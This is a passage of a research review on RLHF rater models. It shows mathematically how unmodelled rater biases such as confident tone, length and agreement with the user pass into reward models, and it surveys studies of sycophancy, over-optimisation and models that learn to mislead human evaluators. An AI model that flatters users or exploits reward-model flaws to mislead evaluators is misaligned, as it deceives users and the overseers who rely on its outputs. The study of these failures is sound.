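The record best supports two explanations for why researchers started with logistic noise rather than models of human bias: they wanted a method that worked at scale, and they expected to improve raters' judgement directly. They stated both aims at the time, and several of them worked on both RLHF and ways to help judges.

Quick results and vote-based tests better explain why the simple model lasted, although this is mostly inference. The lack of bias models for text was an obstacle, but not for biases as easy to measure as copying.

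The explanations with the least evidence are that researchers left out bias because raters do not plan, or because bias cannot be identified from choices alone. Neither the 2017 paper nor the 2019 paper gives these reasons. They may still have mattered, since papers rarely list every idea their authors rejected, and Christiano had thought hard about identifiability two years before he co-wrote the 2017 paper.

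## What a reward model learns when the assumed rater is wrong

Leaving out a term for raters' bias has a cost, and we can derive it from the logistic formula. Suppose raters respond to r + b, where r is what an answer is worth to them and b is a bonus for some feature, such as a confident tone, that adds nothing to its worth. With β = 1, the share of raters who pick A over B is

p = σ(r(A) + b(A) − r(B) − b(B)).

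The reward model knows nothing about the bonus. It assigns the pair a gap, g, and predicts that a share σ(g) of raters will pick A. With many votes, its average loss on the pair is

L(g) = −p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log σ(−g).

The slope of this loss is σ(g) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(g) = p, which means that

g = (r(A) + b(A)) − (r(B) + b(B)).

The same holds for every pair. A reward model flexible enough to fit all the votes therefore converges to r + b, apart from a constant for each prompt.

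### A worked example

Suppose answer A is worth 1.0 and answer B is worth 0.5, but raters add 1.0 to B for its confident tone. They respond as though B were worth 1.5, so σ(0.5), or 62%, of them pick B. The reward model learns to score B 0.5 higher than A, although A is worth 0.5 more.

Collecting more votes narrows the reward model's estimate around the wrong value. The standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of votes and p is the probability that a vote favors B. If the votes split as expected, the 95% interval for B's lead after 10 votes runs from about −0.8 to 1.8, which still includes the true value of −0.5. The interval excludes the true value after 100 votes, when it runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and after 10,000 votes it runs from 0.46 to 0.54.

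Reinforcement learning then magnifies the mistake. With the usual KL penalty, a gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer by exp(0.5/τ). At τ = 0.1 this is e⁵, or about 148. If the language model was equally likely to give either answer at the start, it ends up giving B 99.3% of the time, even though 38% of raters preferred A. The average true value of its answers falls from 0.75 to 0.50. (At τ = 1, it would give B 62% of the time, exactly matching the votes.)

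A bonus reverses a pair only when it favours the worse answer by more than the difference in value. If A were worth 2.0, most raters would still pick it. A bonus can even be harmless on average, if confident answers tend to be the better ones. For a small step away from the starting model, the average true value rises when

Var(r) + Cov(r, b) > 0,

where the variance and covariance are over the starting model's answers. The covariance is negative when the answers with the larger bonuses tend to be worse. In the example the variance is 0.0625 and the covariance is −0.125, so training does harm from the first step.

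### Errors that leave the order intact

Suppose instead that raters have no bias towards B but carelessly choose at random in 10% of judgements, and the reward model does not allow for this. Without these lapses, 62% of raters would pick A. With them, the share is 0.9 × 0.62 + 0.05, or 61%, and the learned gap is ln(0.61/0.39), or about 0.45 instead of 0.5. A still has the higher learned reward, because random choices pull every share towards 50% but never past it.

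Changing β for all raters at once cannot undo the bias. A reward model that assumes a different β will fit a gap of 0.5/β, so B leads at every positive β, by 1.0 at β = 0.5 and by 0.1 at β = 5. A larger β limits the harm by shrinking the gap, but it weakens training towards good answers just as much. At β = 5, training still favours B by 2.7 to 1. A negative β would put A first, but it assumes that raters prefer worse answers everywhere, so it would also reverse every pair they had judged correctly.

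Position bias, a tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first, is much easier to deal with. Let c be the bonus for coming first and g the true gap in A's favour. If each answer comes first half the time, the share of raters who pick A is

½σ(g + c) + ½σ(g − c).

Shuffling makes a systematic bias behave like noise. When g is zero, exactly 50% of raters across the two halves pick A, and that share rises with g, so a majority always picks the better answer. With g = 0.5 and c = 1, 60% of raters pick A and the learned gap is 0.40.

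| How raters err | Share who pick A | Learned lead of A | Odds after training at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic noise only | 62% | 0.50 | 148 to 1 for A |
| 10% lapses as well | 61% | 0.45 | 88 to 1 for A |
| Bonus of 1 for coming first, order shuffled | 60% | 0.40 | 52 to 1 for A |
| Bonus of 1 for coming first, B always first | 38% | −0.50 | 148 to 1 for B |
| Bonus of 1 for B's tone | 38% | −0.50 | 148 to 1 for B |

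Shuffling works because a researcher can change an answer's position without changing the answer. The researcher can also calculate the size of the position bias from the votes. The log-odds of picking A are 1.5 when A comes first and −0.5 when it comes second, and half the difference is c, which is 1 here. A confident tone, by contrast, moves with the answer, so shuffling can't separate the two. A researcher could write two versions of an answer that differ only in tone, but the votes would show how much raters like the tone, not whether liking it is a mistake.

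### Simulated people who plan badly

Real biases may be messier than a fixed bonus, and researchers cannot look up what a real person wants in order to check what a system has learned. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated people with known rewards and a range of biases. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines how a perfect planner values a situation s:

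V(s) = the maximum over actions a of the average of [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The Bellman equation defines the value of a situation as the most any action can yield, counting the immediate reward plus the value of the next situation, s′, discounted by γ. Chan and colleagues produced each bias by altering one part of the equation.

| Part of the equation | Alteration | Simulated person |
|---|---|---|
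| The maximum | A Boltzmann-weighted average | Chooses noisily |
| The average over outcomes | Probabilities tilted towards good or bad outcomes, or made more or less certain | Is optimistic or pessimistic, or misjudges how much control they have |
| The reward | Large amounts shrunk, and losses weighted differently from gains | Follows a version of prospect theory |
| The sum | Partly replaced by the larger of the two terms | Cares about the most intense moment |
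| The discount | A lower γ, a cut-off after a few steps, or hyperbolic discounting | Is short-sighted |

They placed these people in 20 random environments, each with ten situations and two actions. Three numbers determined the reward, and each could take four values, which gave 64 candidate rewards. The system received up to 30 steps of behaviour and applied Bayes' rule exactly. Exact inference avoided the problem Shah and colleagues had, where an imprecise planner hid most of the benefit of modelling the bias.

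The measure of success was log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the system assigns to the true reward. A system that has learned nothing and assigns equal probability to 64 candidate rewards has a log loss of 4.2. One that assigns the true reward a probability of only 1% does worse, with a log loss of 4.6.

Chan and colleagues found that modelling a biased person as merely noisy (Boltzmann-rational with β = 10) could lead to worse results than ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping the prior. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. The system infers that the distant reward can't be much better than the near one. Similarly, the language model in the worked example would have given better answers without training on the votes.

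The system did not need a perfect model of the bias, however. It often did better than with the noise-only assumption as long as it assumed the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. It also did better than with noise alone when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, for example by assuming a low γ for a person who stopped planning after a few steps.

Some biased people were easier to learn from than rational ones, provided the system modelled them correctly. With 30 steps of behaviour and each type of bias at its best setting, this was true of every type except the one based on prospect theory.

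A driving simulation shows why. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars no matter how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans three steps ahead also merges if speed matters little, but swerves off the road to overtake if it matters a lot. There were four candidate rewards, so a system that had learned nothing would have a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. The actual system's log loss was 1.383 after observing the seven-step driver and 0.690 after observing the three-step driver. The second figure is about what it would be if the system had narrowed four equally likely candidates down to two.

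Chan and colleagues even suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. But a bias helps a system only if the system accounts for it, and the researchers simulated all the people in the study using equations they had written themselves. The study measures how much a good model of human error could help, but it doesn't show how to get one.

### Fitting β to biased people

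Ghosal and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, which kept the noise-only model but fitted β to each person using feedback on tasks where the person was pursuing a known reward. Their simulated people moved around a ten-by-ten grid with squares of four colours, each colour carrying an unknown reward. The system used 20 pieces of feedback to fit β and then five to infer a new reward. The researchers measured regret on a scale where 0 means doing as well as someone who knows the true reward and 1 means doing no better than chance.

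For people who were both short-sighted and focused on the most intense moments, the default β of 1 gave an average regret of 0.37. Fitting β cut this to 0.11, and a perfect model of both biases gave 0.05. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the last two figures are hard to tell apart. Fitting β also helped with short-sighted comparisons. It did not help with optimism, and regret grew as people became more optimistic or pessimistic.

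A better β could not identify the true reward when the person was extremely optimistic or extremely short-sighted. With extreme optimism, all the candidate rewards made the noise-only model fit the person's behaviour about equally badly, while many rewards made it fit well when the person was extremely short-sighted.

They also found that overestimating β, which makes the system overconfident, does more harm than underestimating it. In a study with seven people, fitting β improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult to give by using slippery controls. It made little difference to learning from comparisons, nearly all of which people answered correctly.

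These results are consistent with the finding that changing β cannot repair the order of two answers, because β changed how confident the system was in its conclusions. Ghosal and colleagues' system weighed a fixed set of candidate rewards, and a lower β kept a few poor choices from having too much influence. The system could then rely more on the rest of the evidence, which roughly supported the right conclusion. If all the evidence had supported the wrong conclusion, a lower β would only have made the system reach it more slowly.

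### Careless and short-sighted raters

The people in these studies mostly gave demonstrations. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, simulated raters who compare clips of a robot, much as Christiano and colleagues' contractors had. One simulated rater was perfect. The others each had one departure from perfection:

- The noisy rater followed the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.
- The careless rater gave the wrong answer 10% of the time.
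- The short-sighted rater gave each step of a clip 0.9 times the weight of the step after it.
- Two further raters skipped pairs in which neither clip was any good, or called close pairs equal.

Lee and colleagues trained two algorithms, one an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with perfect raters and those who skipped pairs or declared ties, but often did poorly with the careless and noisy raters. Label smoothing, which they tried on one walking task, barely helped with careless mistakes.

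So errors that leave the order intact can still do harm. They average out only with enough votes, and in these experiments the system had at most a few thousand votes for the walking tasks and 20,000 for the robot arm. The careless rater's votes also don't show how much better one clip is than another. A rater who is otherwise perfect picks the better clip 90% of the time whether it is slightly or vastly better, so the logistic formula gives a gap of 2.2 in both cases.

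Lee and colleagues drew no conclusion about the short-sighted rater. In a clip of 50 steps, this rater gives about 65% of the weight to the last ten steps. This weighting could distort the reward a great deal. But if each behaviour is equally likely to appear early or late in a clip, the effect may partly cancel out, as position bias does when a researcher shuffles the answers.

### Raters who judge decisions instead of outcomes

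A rater model can also be wrong about what raters pay attention to. The usual model for clips adds up the rewards within each clip, a total known as the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that raters respond to regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

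regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end)),

where V is the most reward that is still available from a given point.

For example, suppose a robot starts five steps from its goal and each step gives a reward of −1. In the first clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. After the first clip, the robot can still finish with a total of −5, the best possible, so the regret is 0. After the second, the best total it can still reach is −9, which is 4 lower, so the regret is 4. The regret model puts this difference into the logistic formula and predicts that 98% of raters will prefer the first clip.

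The researchers tested both models on judgements from people who had learned a delivery game, in which a van earns money for reaching its destination and loses money for hitting a sheep. After dropping participants who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 judgements from 50 people. The average log loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for tossing a coin. This means the regret model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 57%, against 54% for partial return. The improvement was modest, but the rewards the regret model learned from small samples of judgements also led to better driving. With large samples, both models led to nearly perfect driving.

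If raters judge by regret, a learner that assumes partial return will infer a reward of r + b for each step, where the bonus b is V(s′) − V(s). This bonus is large but need not do any harm, because the gains and losses in V cancel over a whole journey except at the two ends. Every route from the same start to the same goal therefore gets the same total bonus. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists this kind of change, called potential shaping, among those that leave the ranking of policies unchanged. A bonus for a confident tone does not cancel in this way, so it can change the ranking.

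Partial return has a more serious weakness that does not depend on how raters judge. Adding the same constant to every step's reward does not change comparisons between clips of equal length, but it can change which behaviour is best. For example, a robot that receives −1 per step should reach its goal quickly, but if the learner adds 2 to every step, the robot receives +1 per step and should avoid the goal forever. Knox and colleagues report that this problem arose "dramatically" in their experiments. They prove that the regret model does not have it, but their proof assumes that raters can recognise the best behaviour, which people often cannot do in a hard task.

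### How much error is too much

No rater model is exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to only a slightly wrong reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives two opposing answers.

Their first theorem shows that a small error in the assumed model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose reward the system infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

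In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ sets whether they like high or low numbers. The system sees one choice and infers θ by assuming the person follows the Boltzmann formula. The person does follow it, except that when θ is very close to 0, they give a billion times the usual weight to a tiny interval containing the number the system saw. The interval can be so narrow that the person's overall behaviour barely changes. But if the number was high, the system will infer that the person likes high numbers, even though a θ near 0 would explain the choice far better.

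The second theorem is more encouraging. It limits the expected squared error in the reward to

(2/c) × KL(π* ‖ π̃),

where π* is how the person really behaves, π̃ is the assumed model, and the KL divergence is an average over the situations the person meets. If the model's divergence from the person halves, so does the limit on the error. The theorem requires that a single reward best explains the data and that the probabilities are strongly log-concave. This means that the logarithm of each probability, as a function of the reward, curves downwards at a rate of at least c. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better must never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which this fails.

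They then tested whether the error behaves this well in practice. On small maps and in the Lunar Lander game, they simulated people who misjudged the controls, didn't plan far enough ahead or were still learning. They also recorded ten real players and trained a program to imitate them. They started with a model of a near-perfect player and mixed in more and more of this program. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model came closer to the real players. However, this mixing moves the model straight towards the real players, while a researcher who adds a plausible bias to a rater model may move it further from how raters behave.

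Hong and colleagues consider their first theorem unlikely to matter in practice, because it requires a person whose errors fall exactly on the observed actions. This argument is less reassuring for language models, because reinforcement learning searches for answers with high scores, and developers often collect the next round of votes on those answers. If raters overrate some rare kind of answer, training will tend to find it and make the model produce more of it.

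The second theorem also doesn't guarantee that the reward model will prefer the right answer. The worked example satisfies its conditions if the gap between A and B must lie between −1 and 1. The divergence between the biased raters and the logistic model is about 0.12 and c is about 0.105, so the theorem limits the squared error to about 2.3. The true gap is 0.5 and the learned gap is −0.5, so the squared error is 1, which is within that limit even though the reward model prefers the wrong answer.

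Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, make a similar objection. Two reward functions can be very close in squared distance yet rank all behaviour in opposite ways, or be very far apart and rank it identically. They also object that in most real cases many rewards fit the data equally well, and they call strong log-concavity "rather opaque". Their measure of distance removes differences that don't affect the ranking, such as constants and scale, and runs from 0, for rewards that rank all behaviour identically, to 1. In the worked example, the distance between the true and learned rewards is 1, and it would still be 1 if B's false lead were only 0.001.

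On this stricter measure, Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' experiments, which tested a few natural biases, whereas Skalse and Abate asked which kinds of misspecification a method is guaranteed to tolerate.

Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answers that question exactly for the standard models, given unlimited data:

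- A system that assumes perfect behaviour has no guarantee against any error.
- A system that assumes the Boltzmann formula learns the correct ranking of all policies only if its one mistake is the value of β.
- The same system still learns which policies are best, if the person takes the best action more often than any other.
- No standard model is safe against a wrong discount rate or wrong beliefs about what actions do.

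The third result matches the worked examples, where lapses leave the better answer as the most common choice but the bonus for tone does not. The last result requires the learned reward to have exactly the same best policies as the true reward. According to the paper, a nearly correct discount rate should give nearly correct results.

### Which results apply to text

The r + b result applies directly to text, because it concerns comparisons and makes no assumption about planning. Raters of finished answers do not plan, so most of Chan and colleagues' biases and Skalse and Abate's warning about discount rates do not apply to them. Even a false belief about what actions do will not affect someone who compares two attempts that have already happened, as Ghosal and colleagues point out. (Raters who see only part of what a system did are another matter, and later work models them.)

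The benefit of fitting β mostly does not carry over to language-model reward models. Ghosal and colleagues' candidate rewards all had the same overall size, so rescaling the rewards could not substitute for fitting β. A language-model reward model can scale its scores up or down to suit any β. Using a separate β for each rater could still make a difference, because it would change how much each rater's votes count.

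The choice between regret and partial return also makes no difference when both clips start from the same point and run to the end of the task with no chance events, as Knox and colleagues note. Two answers to the same prompt meet these conditions unless the conversation continues. If it does, a rater might prefer a clarifying question to a hasty answer because it could lead to a better answer later, and a reward model that treats each reply as complete will credit that later value to the question itself.

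Knox and colleagues' study of clips has a result that also matters for text. If raters never made mistakes, their comparisons of outcomes would not reveal whether a gamble was worth taking. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of gaining 11 or losing 10. A perfect rater prefers the win to playing safe and playing safe to the loss. They would give the same answers if the win were worth only 9, which would make the gamble a bad one. The system infers how much better one outcome is than another from the noise in people's choices. If its model of that noise is wrong, it may rank every pair correctly and still gamble when it should not.

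A chatbot takes this kind of gamble when it decides whether to guess or admit that it doesn't know. Suppose a correct guess is worth 1 more than "I don't know" and a wrong guess is worth 10 less. The chatbot should guess only when it is at least 10/11, or 91%, sure. Now suppose raters compare each kind of guess with "I don't know", and 10% of their judgements are random lapses that the reward model doesn't account for. The reward model learns gaps of about 0.89 and 2.94 instead of 1 and 10. The second gap shrinks so much because the lapses limit the preferred answer to 95% of the votes, which caps the learned gap at ln 19, or about 2.94. The chatbot will now guess whenever it is more than 77% sure. This is too often, even though the raters have no bias towards guessing and the reward model ranks all three outcomes correctly.

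Ghosal and colleagues' calibration tasks may be more useful for text than the β they fitted with them. Researchers could ask raters to judge only accuracy, using answers whose accuracy is already known. If raters consistently prefer the more confident of two equally accurate answers, that preference is an estimate of b. This method assumes that raters make the same mistakes when applying a standard they are given as when applying their own, which is similar to Shah and colleagues' assumption that people plan the same way across tasks.

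## Rater biases found in trained language models

Questions with known answers can also help researchers test whether raters' biases have reached real language models. A trained model's flattery of its users has at least three possible causes. Raters may have voted for flattering answers. The reward model may have fitted their votes badly, for example by relying on a feature that often accompanies good answers. Or training may have pushed the language model towards odd answers that the reward model scores far too highly, a problem known as over-optimisation.

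Raw votes show what raters chose, without any errors from a reward model. A reward model's scores on a fixed set of answers reflect both the raters' biases and the reward model's errors in fitting their votes. The behaviour of a language model trained with the reward model may also reflect over-optimisation.

Even raw votes don't show whether a rater's choice reflects a bias or a real preference, as with the copied summaries of 2019. Sometimes raters have no settled preference for a bias to distort. Ghafouri and colleagues describe raters who have no real preference about a routine exchange but must rate it anyway, and others who judge a mixed answer by whichever feature stands out.

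A trusted answer lets researchers tell raters' mistakes from their tastes. If raters are looking for the correct solution to a maths problem and choose a wrong one, they have made a mistake. The best evidence therefore comes from tasks with checkable answers, and we know much less about rater errors on advice, essays and jokes.

### Five reward models tested in 2026

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, mostly on questions with known answers. Four were among the best available, and the fifth was an older one built on the language model DeBERTa.

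One test for length bias used school maths problems, each with a generated correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer that was almost three times as long. Padding changed how often all five reward models scored the correct answer above the wrong one, though it should have made no difference. The older model did no better than chance with the shorter correct answers and much better with the padded ones. Several of the newer models did worse with the padded answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

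| Bias | Test | Result | Did a simple correction help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Pad the correct answer | All five affected, some in opposite directions | Yes |
| Overconfidence | Add "I'm not entirely sure" to an answer | All five scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones; hedging the correct answer cut accuracy by 22.6% on average | Yes |
| Answer order | Move the correct option within a list | All five affected, with differences of 2% to 28% between positions | Yes, for three models |
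| Agreement with the user | Have the user suggest a wrong answer | Models favoured the suggestion in 24% to 63% of questions they otherwise got right | No |
| Model-specific style | Compare scores with how typical an answer is of each of ten language models | Correlations of about 0.1 on average, and up to 0.4 for individual models | No simple correction expected to work |

The correction works on the list of numbers, h, that a reward model computes for each answer before turning it into a score. To correct for overconfidence, for example, Fein and colleagues averaged h over hedged answers and over the same answers without the hedge. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction, p. They then removed the part of h that lies along this direction:

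h′ = h − (p·h)p.

This requires no retraining and lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark by at most 0.8 percentage points, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The same method failed to correct the bias towards agreeing with the user. When it made reward models less likely to favour users' wrong suggestions, it also made them less likely to favour correct ones, or caused other problems. Fein and colleagues concluded that the reward models do not represent agreement separately from useful information. This is plausible, since a user's suggestion is often a good clue to the right answer.

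Over-optimisation cannot explain the biases in the table, because the researchers measured them without training a language model on the scores. But they did not compare the scores with the votes behind them, so the biases could come from the raters or from a poor fit to their votes. The length bias could also come from developers' attempts to correct for rater bias.

### Raters' liking for familiar text

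Research on human ratings can also rule out poor fitting. In mode collapse, a trained model gives a narrow range of answers. Someone who asks for a joke about coffee five times may get the same joke each time. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to raters who favour familiar text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to believe statements that are easy to read.

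The paper assumes that raters respond to

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x),

apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. Here r_true is the answer's real value, π_ref is the language model before preference training, and α is the strength of the bias. This is the r + b of the earlier derivation, with a bonus for answers that the starting model finds likely. Under the standard RLHF objective, the best trained model is then

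π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/τ) × exp(r_true(x, y)/τ).

Suppose α is 0.2 and τ is 0.1, which makes the exponent 3. If the starting model produces one joke three times as often as another that is equally funny, the trained model will produce it 27 times as often. With no bias, the ratio would stay at 3.

To estimate α, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. The paper takes 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and compares how likely each answer is, per token, under two large models without preference training. The more likely, or more typical, answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. An answer's chance of getting the higher rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in typicality went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

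This is good evidence that raters like predictable answers, but it is less clear that this preference is a mistake. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be more predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that text sampled to be improbable is often defective. The estimates of α use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so we cannot use the estimates directly in the formula to predict how far a model will collapse.

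*Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites evidence that AI judges, like people, favour text they find easy to predict. It reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes which text it prefers as a judge. Mode collapse isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are too diverse, depending on the model and dataset, although it accepts that preference training has reduced diversity.

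### Agreement with the user

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

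It is hard to tell how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and did not report a test that removed only the ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

OpenAI's user testing does suggest that users' own preferences played a part. The small number of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. If the reward model had simply misread people's ratings, we would expect them to have liked it less. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. If users later regretted what they had rated highly, this was a form of temptation, like Alice's stop for donuts.

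In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found signs that raters prefer replies that agree with the user. They asked GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used the results to predict which reply people preferred. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer truthful replies.

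However, a reply that matches the user's beliefs may be agreeing with a user who is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* therefore used an AI grader to judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. The table shows how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Who voted | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
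|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of a user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Raters' liking for well-founded agreement cannot easily explain the 23.4-point preference in Chatbot Arena. But the other two datasets show little or no such preference on the same kind of claim, so not all raters share it. The grader's view of which moral claims are invalid is also more open to dispute than the answer to a maths problem.

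Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest why datasets might differ. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will favour an answer that repeats it. The Chatbot Arena result fits this, and so does the GPT-4o case, where users rated replies to their own messages. Neither is a proper test, because the datasets also differ in topics, models and instructions.

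### From biased scores to sycophantic models

Shapira and colleagues also worked out when training makes sycophancy worse. Under weak optimisation, a model becomes more likely to endorse a false belief if its answers that agree with the belief receive a higher average reward than those that correct it.

This can differ from what most raters prefer. Suppose nine of ten agreeing answers each win 60% of votes against a correction, but the tenth is so obviously wrong that it wins only 1%. Agreeing answers win 54% of votes overall, but their average log-odds of winning are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.09, so a reward model that fits the votes exactly will score the correction slightly higher on average.

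The researchers then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user pushed for a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

Next, they sampled several answers to each prompt from a language model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Sampling more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where agreement scored higher on average, and reduced it where correction did. Optimisation therefore amplified whichever tendency the reward model already had, so over-optimisation alone does not explain the sycophancy. The experiment doesn't show where the reward models got that tendency. Shapira and colleagues trace it to raters only in their theory, which assumes unlimited votes and a reward model that can fit any pattern.

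Sharma and colleagues' results with Anthropic's Claude 2 were more mixed. Some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, including a tendency to repeat users' mistakes. But that tendency fell when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of 32 answers from another model. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so its earlier training probably contributed.

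In the test with 266 misconceptions, the reward model chose among 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, the chosen answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truth would have reduced this to about 25%, so most of these failures came from the reward model's choices rather than a lack of truthful answers. The crowdworkers' votes on the same misconceptions suggest that non-expert raters would have made some of these mistakes too.

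### Confident wording that hides errors

The clearest evidence of bias in raters themselves comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the results. Because a change of tone might also change how many errors a model makes, the researchers also carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

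Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more of them when the writing was assertive. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. A taste for confident writing does not explain this, because the crowdworkers' task was to say whether an answer contained a false statement, not whether they liked it. (The researchers acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased.)

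Overall ratings had a similar problem. A separate group scored the answers for quality, and their scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. In another experiment, factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusing to answer did.

The evidence that this bias reached trained models was preliminary. Meta's Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, wrote more assertively than Cohere's Command 52B at the same perceived quality. But the two models differed in size, developer and training data, and Command had also learned from preference scores.

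A year later, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training a model on human approval raised evaluators' error rates. A poorly fitted reward model cannot fully explain this, because evaluators should have been able to reject bad answers that exploited only flaws they did not share with the reward model. Over-optimisation may still have made the problem worse by finding answers that people were especially likely to misjudge.

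Fein and colleagues' results suggest that reward models still favour confidence. In one test, they added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the reward models preferred higher confidence when the answer was more likely to be right. The correlation ranged from almost zero to 0.35. Their correction for the bias roughly doubled it for one model, from 0.18 to 0.39. Applied at the same strength to the best model, the correction cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, apparently because it removed information about accuracy along with the bias.

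### How a small preference for length grew

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found a length bias that came more from the reward model than from raters. They applied RLHF to 7-billion-parameter models using three preference datasets. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, they grouped answers by length and measured the gain within each group. They also trained models on a reward that depended only on how close an answer was to a target length.

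| Dataset | Source of preferences | Average length before and after, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human votes | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | Upvotes on a website | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | Generated automatically | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates are against the model before RLHF, so 50% would mean no improvement. The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one in all three cases. AI systems judged the comparisons and may have favoured longer answers. Such a preference cannot fully explain the results, because in WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer answers than the length-only reward did, but those answers won less often.

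Raters favored longer answers only slightly, but the WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. It predicted only 61.5% of votes correctly, and length seems to have been easier for it to learn than whatever else raters cared about. The earlier r + b result assumes that a reward model can fit every vote and so reproduces raters' bias at its true size. A reward model that misses most of what raters value can exaggerate the bias.

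When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the correlation with length disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. In RLCD, balancing only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62.

Over-optimisation was not the main cause either. The researchers tried a stronger KL penalty, a direct penalty on length and other changes to reinforcement learning. These often limited the growth in length, but answers still became longer than before RLHF, and some of the changes stopped training from working at all.

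Later work has made length easier to control, though Fein and colleagues found that developers can overcorrect. Fixing one bias may also leave others in place. *BA-DPO* (2026) treats each annotator's preference for length as a separate bias, and its experiments show that correcting for length does not remove a bias towards a second attribute.

### Biases without human raters

An automatic procedure produced RLCD's preferences by labelling an answer as worse if the model had been told to be unhelpful. No person compared the answers, so RLCD's length bias cannot have come directly from human votes.

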